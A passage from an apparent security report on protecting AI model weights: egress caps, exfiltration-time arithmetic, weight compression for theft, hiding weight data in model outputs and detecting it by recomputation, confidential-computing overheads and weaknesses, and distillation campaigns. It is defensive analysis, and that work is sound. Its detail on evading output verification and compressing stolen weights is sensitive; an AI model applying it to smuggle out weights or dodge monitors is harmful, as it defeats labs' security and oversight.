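These incidents are not a random sample, because companies often choose whether to disclose them. OpenAI told its employees and board about the messaging hack in April 2023 but informed neither the public nor the FBI, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*. The press reported the hack more than a year later. Press reports also revealed the use of Mythos, and Hacktron's researchers reported themselves. Hugging Face announced its break-in three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. The public record therefore depends heavily on outsiders who noticed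 something and on intruders who wanted people to know.

None of the seven incidents is an established state operation. The judge in Ding's case found too little evidence of intentional collusion with the Chinese government, although the United States later sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The known intruders were an employee, three researchers, a group from an online forum, a hacker and some misdirected agents. Their success suggests that laboratories are vulnerable to attackers with modest resources, but it doesn't show which route a state with a hundred people and a year to prepare would take. An expert quoted in ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* warned that more sophisticated attackers may plant hidden backdoors in AI companies to keep long-term control of them. A company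 with such a backdoor might have no incident to report.

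## Limiting outbound data while thousands of agents work

An intruder who controls the machines running a model still has to get the weights out of the data center. Egress limits target this last step, so they could work even against a state that has been hiding in a company's network for years. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2024) describes the extreme case, in which a company might be able to limit the data leaving its inference servers so tightly that an attacker in full control of them couldn't upload the weights. The servers could still do a normal amount of inference, because text is so much smaller than weights.

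*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic already uses egress limits, citing the company's May 2025 announcement of stricter safeguards. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would require hardware that caps the rate at which data leaves each weight enclave, so that the cap holds even if nobody notices the theft. The draft doesn't set the rate, which depends on the size of the model and the attackers the company expects. It states the condition that "covered models are substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". If they aren't, the company needs other controls.

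The basic calculation is

time to steal = compressed size of the weights ÷ permitted outbound rate.

Behind a capped connection, 150 replicas can't send out a set of weights any faster than ten can. The company has to set the cap according to how much the agents need to send, which depends on how many are busy and how fast they write. The cap has to cover the whole building. If each server had its own limit, a thief could take a different piece of the weights from each one, and more replicas would make the theft faster.

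### Thirty thousand busy agents

Suppose that 30,000 agents each write 50 tokens a second, at about 4 bytes per token. Together they produce 6 megabytes a second, or 518 gigabytes a day. The illustrative model with 5 trillion parameters takes up 10 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, twice the size at which the earlier estimates loaded it. If the company sets the cap just high enough for the agents' text, and a thief can fill the whole channel with weights, the theft takes 19 days. Compressing the text would let the company lower the cap, but the thief can compress the weights too:

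| What the agents send out | Cap per day | Time to steal 10 TB | Time if the thief shrinks the weights 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All their text | 518 GB | 19 days | 1.2 days |
| All their text, compressed tenfold | 52 GB | 193 days | 12 days |
| A tenth of their text, compressed tenfold | 5.2 GB | 1,930 days | 121 days |

The tenfold compression of text is an assumption, and probably requires a language model to do the compressing.

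A thief who filled the whole channel would stop the agents' work, and somebody would notice. But the cap has to allow for the busiest hour, which leaves spare capacity at other times. If only about 3,700 of the 30,000 agents are busy at a typical moment, a rough estimate based on Anthropic's decision counts, a thief could use seven-eighths of the channel without slowing them. A daily quota of 64 gigabytes would leave less spare capacity while still covering that average load, and would lengthen the theft from 19 days to 156.

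*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the average chatbot user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. By that measure, 30,000 busy agents write as much as 17 million users read. RAND's suggested cap for SL4, 5 percent of the weights' size per year, would allow 500 gigabytes a year for this model, and the agents' uncompressed text would use that up in a day. Even the 5.2 gigabytes a day in the last row are nearly four times what the cap allows. The cap also protects less than it seems to, because weights compressed 16-fold would leak in 15 months instead of twenty years.

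People need to read very little of this text. A thousand employees reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 0.7 gigabytes a day, which fits under RAND's cap. Nearly all the rest is traffic between machines, such as commands, code and instructions for experiments. How much of it must cross the boundary depends on where the agents' tools are. In the SL5 draft, the experiments run outside the enclave, so the agents' commands have to cross. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the agents' written reasoning before a response leaves, combining results, or sending out only plans for weaker models to carry out. The "tenth of their text" in the table is a guess at what such filtering could achieve. A company could instead move data-heavy systems into the enclave, where the cap doesn't apply, but it would then have to test and sign all their code.

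The cap applies only to outbound data, which suits coding agents because they read far more than they write. Everything they read can enter the enclave without letting a thief take data out faster, provided the hardware also counts the small acknowledgements that computers send when they receive data.

Slowing a theft helps the company only if it detects the thief in time or the model loses its value first. Rinberg and colleagues point out that security staff can't react in time to a very fast leak but have a chance to stop one that takes days or weeks. After months or years, the stolen model may be obsolete. If the company has a 1 percent chance of noticing the theft each day, a thief who compresses the weights succeeds 99 percent of the time when the theft takes 1.2 days, 89 percent when it takes 12, and 30 percent when it takes 121. A laboratory that automates its research may also replace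 its best model more often, so that a slow theft yields an older model.

### How far a thief can shrink the weights

Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed model still has to run quickly. A thief can accept a damaged model and repair it later with more training. Brown and colleagues built a compression method for this purpose. It splits each layer's weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a short list of standard patterns. It then compresses the remaining errors in the same way, up to four times. After the theft, the thief rebuilds approximate weights from the patterns and trains the model further.

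The paper tests the method on Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. The original model scored 56.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25 percent. After being compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter and retrained on a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the amount used in its original training, it scored 54.9 percent. At 0.58 bits it scored 48.4 percent. The paper describes the 1.15-bit result as 16-fold compression, but starting from 16 bits it is closer to 14-fold.

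A larger model, Qwen2-7B, did much worse, falling from 70.5 percent to 48.5 percent at about 1.5 bits per parameter and reaching only 65.5 percent even at 3 bits. It had only a twentieth as much retraining, which may explain much of the difference. There is also some evidence that large models are easier to compress. The weights of Llama-3-70B stayed close to the originals down to 0.1 bits per parameter, a 160-fold compression, but Brown and colleagues didn't test whether the compressed model could still do anything useful.

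Sixteenfold compression is therefore a reasonable figure for planning, but nobody has shown it for a model anywhere near the frontier. A thief would also lose some ability that MMLU doesn't measure. The small model became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, and long research tasks might suffer more than multiple-choice questions do. The final size is a better guide than the compression ratio, because if a laboratory already stores its model at 4 bits per parameter, the thief can shrink it only about fourfold more but still has roughly 625 gigabytes to send.

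To estimate how much compression helps a thief, Brown and colleagues model an attack on a public chatbot. The attacker controls the inference server and up to 200,000 user accounts, and hides pieces of the weights in the answers those accounts receive. Up to a tenth of each answer can carry hidden data. The time needed is

time = (size of the weights × compression ratio) ÷ (output per account per day × number of accounts × hidden share).

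For a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, or 3.6 terabytes, the paper's upper estimates give:

| What each account receives per day | Full weights | Shrunk 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Also an image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Also 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| Also 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

If a thief can use only text and faces a 0.1 percent chance of detection per day, compressing the model 32-fold raises the chance of success from 0.2 percent to 83 percent. The compression method did not reach that level without a clear loss of ability.

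The type of output affects these times even more than compression does, inside a laboratory too. A 1.5-megabyte image, the size the paper assumes, uses as much data as two hours of an agent's writing at 50 tokens a second. A laboratory that let its agents send out plots, screenshots and recordings would need a much higher cap than one that allowed only text and drew plots outside the enclave from a few numbers.

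### Defences in the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues also tried to make the weights harder to steal or easier to trace. One approach trains the model so that its weights have fewer patterns for a compressor to exploit. This made compression only 3 to 10 percent less effective, which would lengthen a 12-day theft to 13 days at best.

If a theft is slow, the company can change the weights while the thief is still copying them. In the moving-target defence, the server regularly applies a rotation that changes the numbers without changing what the model does, so pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. An attacker can largely undo these rotations by converting every piece to a standard form. In the paper's test on a single layer, only tens of further training steps then made the weights useful. Recovering a whole model this way seemed much harder, so the thief may still need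 some extra time and money.

The most practical of their defences is a forensic watermark, a pattern of tiny changes to the weights that records when and where a copy was made. Adding a 128-bit mark to one layer took a tenth of a second, and the mark remained fully readable after some further training. A laboratory with 150 replicas could give each its own mark and trace leaked weights to the replica they came from. This would help only after a theft, and only if the laboratory could obtain the stolen weights, which a foreign intelligence service would keep secret. Brown and colleagues also didn't test whether a thief could remove the mark on purpose, and compressing the weights to about one bit each might well destroy it.

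### Checking the agents' text for hidden data

The table for 30,000 agents assumes that a thief can use every outbound byte. Rinberg and colleagues propose reducing the usable share by recomputing some of the model's answers and looking for text it shouldn't have written.

A language model writes each token by calculating a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picking one using pseudorandom numbers, which a program generates from a starting value called a seed. Another machine with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore produce the same text. A hacked server that hides data in its answers has to change some tokens, and recomputing the answers exposes the changes.

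Even honest servers don't always reproduce their text exactly. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, and the order can depend on how many sessions share the replica. In the experiments, this left more than one plausible token at about 2 percent of positions. A thief who wants to escape detection can hide data only in tokens the checker would accept. If it would accept k tokens at some position, the thief can convey at most log₂ k bits there, compared with about 16 bits if any token in the vocabulary were allowed. The sum of these limits over all positions is the most data the thief can hide, however the thief encodes it.

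In the proposed system, a gateway logs every request with its answer and seed. A separate verification server reruns a random sample of requests on trusted software and scores how likely each token is, given the seed and normal rounding errors. It classifies a low-scoring token as suspicious if the model ranked it among its top few candidates, and as dangerous otherwise.

Rinberg and colleagues tested this on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, a thief could use less than 0.5 percent of the channel without detection, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. For the 30,000 agents, 1.2 days would become about 240 days, and stealing the full weights would take more than ten years. Compressing the agents' text would add little protection, because the ceiling applies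 to each token regardless of its size in bytes, but sending fewer tokens would still help.

The paper also proves a tighter limit for cases where the thief's outside partner can't learn the seed and the hacked server has little time to search for convenient answers. If 2 percent of positions allow two choices each, the thief can hide about one bit in every fifty tokens, and even the shrunken weights would take more than five years to smuggle out. An attacker might find prompts that leave more positions open, which would weaken this limit.

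It is unclear how many false alarms the method would cause, because the paper's abstract gives a rate of under 1 percent and its list of results gives 0.01 percent. Thirty thousand busy agents write about 130 billion tokens a day, so a system that checked all of them would wrongly flag up to 1.3 billion at the higher rate and 13 million at the lower one, too many for people to review in either case. Software would have to combine the scores by user, machine or period before alerting anyone, and the paper leaves each company to decide how.

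Checking the model's output probably takes a modest amount of compute, though Rinberg and colleagues estimate this instead of measuring it. Checking finished text takes less compute than writing it because the model can process all the tokens in one pass, typically with three to ten times the throughput. The company also doesn't have to check every message. If 1 percent of messages carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least a hundred.

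However, the verification server needs its own copy of the weights. If 150 replicas write the agents' text, checking all of it might take 15 to 50 more replicas, while checking a small sample might take only one or two. These copies would run on separate software, and possibly different hardware, which gives a thief another system to attack. But a verification server only has to send out its verdicts, so the company can cap its outbound data far more tightly than the agents'.

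The experiments didn't cover some of the conditions that research agents would create. The method became slightly less effective as prompts grew from 4,000 to 12,000 tokens, and an agent's prompt can be ten times longer than that. The experiments also left out speculative decoding, which laboratories use to speed up their agents. Some versions of it give a thief more room to hide data. The method fails if the attacker can alter the logs, choose the seeds or take over the verification server. It also covers only what the model writes. Interpretability researchers record huge numbers of values from inside the model, and rerunning the agents' text wouldn't reveal weights hidden among those values.

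### Closing the fast connections

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the risk of leaving outbound data uncapped with a fictional theft. In February 2027, Chinese spies use an insider's credentials to steal a model of about 3 terabytes from the leading US company. About 25 servers running the model each leak a different 4 percent of it, slowly enough not to stand out in a data centre that can send around 100 gigabytes a second. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours. Having many copies helps the thieves because each server has to send only a small piece. If the whole building had a strict cap, using 25 servers would be no faster than using one.

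After the theft, the company closes many of its fast outbound connections. Its next model takes up about 10 terabytes, and stealing it in the same way would now take over three months, which implies a limit of at most about 110 gigabytes a day. The 30,000 agents' uncompressed text would be almost five times that limit. By March 2027, the company in the story runs far more agents, 200,000 copies of its model working at thirty times human thinking speed. If people think at ten words a second, as the scenario assumes, these agents write about 31 terabytes a day, and less than half a percent of that could leave the building uncompressed.

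In the scenario, limiting outbound data hinders research fairly little. That is plausible if the agents' tools and experiments are behind the same boundary as the model, because then little besides reports has to leave. The three months needed to copy the weights out are less reassuring, because a thief who shrank the weights 16-fold would need only about six days.

In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) judges a company's protection of its weights by whether it can prevent a theft within two months. Dean considers restricting fast connections out of data centres the main challenge in protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders. To steal a 10-terabyte model in two months, a thief has to move about 167 gigabytes a day. The 30,000 agents' raw text takes up three times as much, so a cap that allowed all of it would fail Dean's test even if the thief couldn't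 compress the weights. If the text were compressed tenfold, a cap just large enough for it would prevent the theft of the full 10 terabytes within two months, but not the theft of weights compressed to 625 gigabytes.

### Why links between sites break the cap

These figures assume that the weights never have to cross the boundary. A laboratory that trains its model at one site and runs it at another needs an exception for the link between them, and a thief could use that exception too. Even when spread over the week, a weekly 10-terabyte update averages 1.4 terabytes a day, nearly three times as much as the agents' uncompressed text, and gives a thief on that link a complete model each week.

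Sending only the changes to the weights helps if those changes are small. Suppose that each weekly update is 100 gigabytes, or 1 percent of the size of the weights. A thief who could use the whole allowance would need almost two years to steal the full weights, but only 44 days if the weights were compressed 16-fold. Training a single model across several sites is harder to fit under a cap, because the sites may have to exchange corrections to most of the weights many times a day.

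In *AI 2027*, fast fibre cables let the company's data-centre campuses work almost as if they were next door to each other. In the scenario, the cables also give attackers another way in, and the company updates its model's weights every day. Unless all of this work happens at one site, the fast links have to lie inside the protected boundary, and the cap on outbound data can apply only to connections that leave the whole network. Data on a cable between two campuses would still be encrypted, but the cap would not limit how much of it an attacker could copy.

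In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues avoid this by keeping each weight enclave in a single facility and forbidding direct network links between enclaves. If a transfer is too large for the cap, staff have to carry the data under guard on encrypted drives. They acknowledge that this may make training across several sites impossible, or at least require very different methods. They speculate that sites could run reinforcement learning separately and exchange their corrections by courier once a day. They leave open whether encryption, even with several devices in a row, could ever make a long-distance link safe enough against a state.

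## Measured costs of running inference on protected hardware

An egress limit slows a thief who can already read the weights, while confidential computing should keep a thief from reading them, even one who fully controls the server. The hardware sets aside a protected area, or enclave, whose memory the server's own operating system and administrators can't read. This protection slows inference somewhat, so a laboratory has to run more replicas to make up for the lost speed.

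### How a server gets the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a reference design. In this design, starting a replica takes five steps:

1. The company encrypts the finished weights and puts the file in ordinary storage. A separate key service holds the decryption key.
2. A loader program on the server starts the enclave, which can communicate with the outside only through one predefined channel. The encrypted file enters through that channel.
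3. The hardware calculates a digital fingerprint of the software in the enclave and signs it. This proof, known as attestation, also contains a one-time public key that the enclave has just created.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the software the company has approved. If they match, it encrypts the decryption key with the one-time public key, so that only this enclave can open it.
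5. The enclave decrypts the weights. On current NVIDIA servers, this happens in protected memory on the host processor, which encrypts the weights again for the trip to the AI chips.

A thief who copies the encrypted weights cannot use them without the key, so the key service becomes the target. If the company uses its cloud provider's key service, an attacker who takes over the company's administrator account can edit the access rule and decrypt the weights. RAND's two highest security levels avoid this by requiring a key that never leaves the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service for very risky models offline except when a replica needs to load, and advise against protecting too many copies with one key. Their design covers only inference, so a thief could still steal the weights from an unencrypted backup left over from training.

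### What the benchmarks found

The early measurements used NVIDIA's Hopper generation of chips, mostly one chip at a time. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) reports that Hopper's H100 chips lost 4 to 8 percent of their throughput with protection turned on, and that the loss shrank as batches and inputs grew. But a frontier model needs many chips, which constantly exchange partial results. Hopper leaves the links between chips unencrypted, while its successor, Blackwell, encrypts them.

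Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, on one server with the protection switched on and off. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives results for Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters. Both used inference software that engineers had adapted to confidential mode. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, and Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, also tested unadapted software, which lost far more:

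| Source | Chips | Model and load | Throughput lost | Replicas to match 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 × B200 | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% | 153 |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | The same | About 3% | 155 |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | The same, but 256-token answers | 14.4% | 176 |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5, 128 requests, 1,024-token prompts | 7.5% | 163 |
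| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5, 256 requests, 8,192-token prompts | 3.6% | 156 |
| Yin and Wang | 1 × B300 | Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters), unadapted software | 27.6% | 208 |
| Verma and Drean | 8 × B300 | Kimi K2.6, 32 requests, unadapted software | 30% | 215 |

The last column is 150 divided by the share of throughput that remains, rounded up. A 10 percent loss, for example, would require 167 replicas, 17 more than the original 150.

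NVIDIA advertises 98 percent of normal performance, which is near the favourable end of its own results. NVIDIA sells the chips, and the business of Tinfoil, where Verma and Drean work, is running models in enclaves, so both companies have an interest in reporting small slowdowns. Tinfoil nevertheless published some of the largest. It also found that adapted software can cut the extra time per token to about 1 percent, which is consistent with the other results. Many of the figures come from single runs, and Asad and Grunseid estimate the noise in theirs at about 2 percentage points.

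### Why the losses vary so much

Protection barely slows the arithmetic. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication on a protected B300 at 99.8 percent of its normal speed. Reading the weights needs no decryption because the chip's fast memory isn't encrypted. An access barrier is supposed to keep the host out instead. The slowdown comes from commands and data moving on or off a chip.

On a B200, protection adds about 12 microseconds to each command the host processor sends to start a calculation. Generating one token for every session can require some 180 of these commands. In a synthetic test by Asad and Grunseid, protection made each step 2.4 times slower when the commands were sent one at a time, but only 4 percent slower when the software recorded the whole sequence and replayed it with a single command. The extra time per step is roughly fixed, so the percentage loss is usually smaller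 for larger batches and larger models, which do more work per step. On a single H200, Verma and Drean report a loss of 8 percent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 1 percent for one with 70 billion.

Unadapted software also leaves the chip idle in confidential mode. After each step, the host has to receive the token the chip generated. Normally the host prepares the next step while the token is being copied, but in confidential mode it has to wait for the copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 34 to 39 percent from this on one chip. After they moved the waiting to a separate worker thread, a larger model on one chip lost under 1 percent in most tests.

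Software can't remove the slowdown caused by encrypting traffic between chips. Encryption takes up 10 to 18 percent of the links' bandwidth, and Verma and Drean found that it also adds 10 to 15 microseconds to every exchange. Splitting a model across more chips requires more exchanges, which explains why MiniMax's slowdown was twice as large on eight chips as on four. Most of this traffic occurs while the chips process a prompt, so the average slowdown per token is smaller for long answers.

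Longer prompts can raise or lower the loss. When pairs of chips split the work of each attention layer, which relates tokens to one another, the loss rose from 9.0 to 14.5 percent as prompts grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. With Qwen3.5, Asad and Grunseid instead let each chip handle attention for its own sessions, and the loss fell from 11.1 to 1.9 percent over the same range of prompt lengths.

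Faster chips can suffer a larger percentage loss, because they shorten the calculations but not the data transfers between host and chip. With the same unadapted software, Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10 percent on a slower Blackwell card and 26 percent on a B300. A planned standard called TDISP would let the host and the chip exchange encrypted data directly, without the intermediate software step used today, but it isn't yet available on the systems they tested.

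### Why research agents may lose more

A research agent often reads a great deal and then writes one short command, which is close to the worst case in the table. Confidential mode also interferes with several of the techniques that let a replica serve more agents:

- Bringing an idle session's working record back into the chips' fast memory more than doubled the wait for the first token in Yin and Wang's test, from 405 to 935 milliseconds. A different scheduling setting brought it down to 413.
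- Speculative decoding adds exchanges between host and chip. It roughly tripled the single-chip overhead in Verma and Drean's tests on Blackwell, to about 70 percent.
- Disaggregation across separate servers usually needs a direct network connection to pass on the working records, and confidential mode blocks it. Asad and Grunseid expect this to make such setups harder, but didn't measure the cost.

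Size is a bigger obstacle because NVIDIA's protection covers at most eight linked chips on a B200 or B300 server. Eight B300s have about 2.3 terabytes of fast memory, while the illustrative 5-terabyte model would need 18 chips for its weights alone. Its replicas would have to span several servers and send their traffic through the slow route. None of the tests above covers that case, so the percentages in the table may be too low for a very large withheld model.

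NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, may solve this. VentureBeat reports that a 72-chip Vera Rubin rack encrypts every data path inside it. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises performance comparable to unprotected systems, but that claim still needs paired tests like those run on Blackwell.

### More copies if the agents keep their speed

The table assumes that every agent can work a little more slowly. If the laboratory wants to keep their speed, it has to put fewer sessions on each replica. Let x be the share of throughput lost. The earlier formula for sessions per replica then becomes

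n = (B × (1 − x) ÷ s − W) ÷ c.

On the illustrative rack at 60 tokens a second, a 10 percent loss cuts the number of sessions from 184 to 145, so 30,000 busy agents need 207 replicas instead of 164. At 100 tokens a second, a loss of only 3 percent raises the number of replicas from 1,000 to 1,305, because even a small slowdown uses up much of the little bandwidth left for the sessions.

The protection probably outweighs the added risk from these extra copies. If a laboratory goes from 150 replicas to 167, the protection only has to cut each replica's separate risk of theft by about 10 percent to offset the increase. An enclave that keeps out administrators and remote intruders should cut that risk by much more. A flaw in the enclave technology itself could still expose all the replicas.

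### Costs outside the benchmarks

Any change to the software in the enclave changes its fingerprint. The company then has to review the new version, approve it in the key service and withdraw approval from the old one. If the old version stays approved, an attacker can start it, exploit a known flaw in it and receive the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend a build process that produces an identical program every time, so that several parties can confirm it matches the code they audited.

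They expect few changes to the enclave program, because it only has to load and run whatever model it receives. But fast inference software changes often. In mid-2026, the common inference programs did not yet include as standard the fixes that removed most of the loss on a single chip. A laboratory that takes months to approve code will run slower software in the meantime and need more replicas.

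Confidential mode also switches off detailed profiling and precise timers on the chip, because an attacker could use them to infer protected data. Engineers therefore have to find faults and bottlenecks mostly from the host. Interpretability research is affected more, because some of its tools can't use recorded command sequences, as Verma and Drean mention. Working without those sequences added 25 to 35 percentage points to the overhead of one common inference program. Training also loses more performance than inference. Asad and Grunseid measured losses of about 10 to 13 percent on eight chips, and Verma and Drean measured 18 to 32 percent.

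Running inference on protected hardware also narrows the choice of chips. All the results in the table come from NVIDIA hardware, so they are a poor guide to what a company would lose on Amazon's or Google's chips. A chip without its own protected mode can work as an extension of the host's enclave, but data then travels to it unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this isn't completely secure. A company that uses several chip families, as Anthropic does, might have to confine the withheld model to one with tested protection.

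Companies that rent their machines may have more hosts to choose from. 界面新闻's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal on October 21. The service lets developers of frontier models use dedicated servers at outside providers while the hardware protects the weights.

### What a state could still attack

Thiergart and colleagues find that today's commercial chips fall short of SL5. Blackwell relies on an enclave in the Intel or AMD host processor to isolate its memory and check its code, so the weights are exposed if either that enclave or the chip's own protection fails. The draft calls for AI chips that can shut out the host by themselves, as a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does.

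The links between chips have a similar weakness. The software that decides which chips can exchange data runs outside the enclave, and Yin and Wang point out that a customer can't verify it through attestation. The customer has to trust whoever operates the host.

Signed code can leak weights too. An attacker might combine individually approved operations into a sequence that sends the weights out, and Thiergart and colleagues know of no current product that prevents this. *IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) describes a partial defence against malicious software inside a server. All the server's traffic passes through a separate computer on the network card, which encrypts the data and sends packets of fixed size at fixed intervals. The software then can't signal to an outsider through the timing or size of its messages. Throughput fell by 1.4 percent in a test with an 8-billion-parameter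 model.

Physical attacks are harder to rule out. Published attacks disturb a chip's voltage, hit it with electromagnetic pulses, or examine and alter its circuits with electron microscopes and ion beams. Lee and colleagues accept that a sufficiently powerful physical attack can break any enclave. They leave such attacks out of their threat model because data centres have guards, cameras and few staff on site, and because a technician can reach only one facility.

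A draft by Thiergart and colleagues notes that chip vendors also exclude physical attacks from their threat models. That is reasonable against hackers and remote administrators, but a state can recruit one of the few technicians with physical access or tamper with a server before delivery. An attacker who gets inside the chip package will find the weights unencrypted in memory. Leaving them unencrypted there is also why protecting the computation adds so little overhead.

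The draft therefore calls for chips that detect tampering and can erase their data in response, and for inspections of critical hardware before its first use. Such chip features take years to develop, and a laboratory can influence them only while the vendor is still designing the chip. A laboratory that wants them by 2028 or 2029 has to start negotiating with vendors now.

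## Copying the model's abilities through internal queries

Protected hardware keeps the weights hidden, but the model still answers every request from an authorized account. Those answers are enough for some thieves, because distillation trains one model (the student) using only the outputs of another (the teacher).

### How a student learns from a teacher

The thief starts with another model, often one whose weights anyone can download, and collects a large set of prompts with the teacher's responses. Training then makes the student better at predicting each response, one token at a time. For a response made of the tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, it reduces

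loss = −Σ log p(tₖ | prompt, t₁ … tₖ₋₁),

where p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote. After enough worked solutions, the student tends to approach new problems the way the teacher would, especially if the responses include the teacher's reasoning as well as its conclusions.

A teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, and the grades then serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese company DeepSeek of using Claude this way. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), how good the student gets depends partly on how many outputs the thief can collect and partly on how much compute is available for training. A thief with few chips therefore gets a weaker student from the same outputs.

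Style is the easiest thing to copy. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained small open models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters found these models' answers about as good as ChatGPT's, but tests of knowledge and coding showed little or no improvement on topics that the copied answers hardly covered. A student model learns a fact from its teacher only if one of the teacher's answers contains it, so copying broad knowledge takes a huge number of queries. Robustness is hard to copy because the student trains mostly on the teacher's good work and seldom on the kinds of mistakes it will make itself, so it learns little about recovering from them.

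Reasoning transfers much better. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most written by its R1 model. One with 32 billion parameters got 91 percent of R1's score on a mathematics competition and 87 percent on a coding test. One with 7 billion parameters got only 70 and 57 percent of R1's scores. DeepSeek also tried large-scale reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model without R1's examples. That model scored 47 percent on the mathematics competition, compared with 72.6 percent for the model of the same size trained on R1's examples.

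Much smaller sets can work if the student is already capable. The s1 project, also from early 2025, trained its student on 1,000 questions with reasoning from a Google Gemini model. The student's score on the same competition rose from 26.7 to 50 percent, while the teacher scored 60 percent. The competition has only 30 questions, so these scores are rough, and competition mathematics is a narrow skill. Nobody has shown that a thousand examples can transfer the ability to run a long research project.

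Some evidence suggests that the gains extend beyond the subjects in the data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes in-house research in which distillation helped a student model progress towards dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, though the copied exchanges contained little about either. The student did not acquire the teacher's safeguards.

### Campaigns through public access

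Anthropic has published by far the most detailed counts of distillation campaigns. Everything in this table is its own accusation against a Chinese company, from its February and September 2026 reports:

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Before February 2026 | Over 13 million | Not given separately | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Moonshot | Before February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Agents, coding, computer vision |
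| DeepSeek | Before February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Not given separately | Reasoning, grading |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | Coding sessions |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day stretch | Reasoning |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day stretch | Reasoning |
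| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given | Reasoning |

The first three campaigns together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The campaigns continued after they were exposed. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic had earlier counted 28.8 million exchanges for Alibaba between April 22 and June 5. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, there were at least 122 million more by the end of July.

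Anthropic says it is highly confident about who was responsible. Its February report cites matching internet addresses, shared payment methods and request metadata. Some of the metadata led to specific DeepSeek researchers, and some matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and supports the export controls that it says distillation undermines.

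OpenAI has offered less evidence. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that the company saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and that the number of users had reached 15,000 by July 28. OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot for a core part of the activity but gave no technical grounds for the accusation.

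US agencies have also accused the Chinese companies. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and calls distillation the core of their AI development. Some of its details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1's release in January.

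None of these disclosures measures how much the student models improved. They are good evidence that companies will work hard to collect a frontier model's answers, but much weaker evidence of how useful those answers were.

The campaigns targeted models on public sale. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. Withholding a model therefore seems to protect it from this kind of mass collection. A thief who wants the withheld model's answers has to get them from inside the laboratory.

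### What changes inside the laboratory

Public services usually hide the model's full reasoning and show a summary. Researchers studying or debugging the model often need the full text. They may also need versions with fewer safety filters, and some will want the probabilities the model assigned to every possible next token, because a student model learns more from these than from the chosen token alone. Safety filters affect which models thieves target. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy hacking skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, and turned to models it thought had weaker safeguards.

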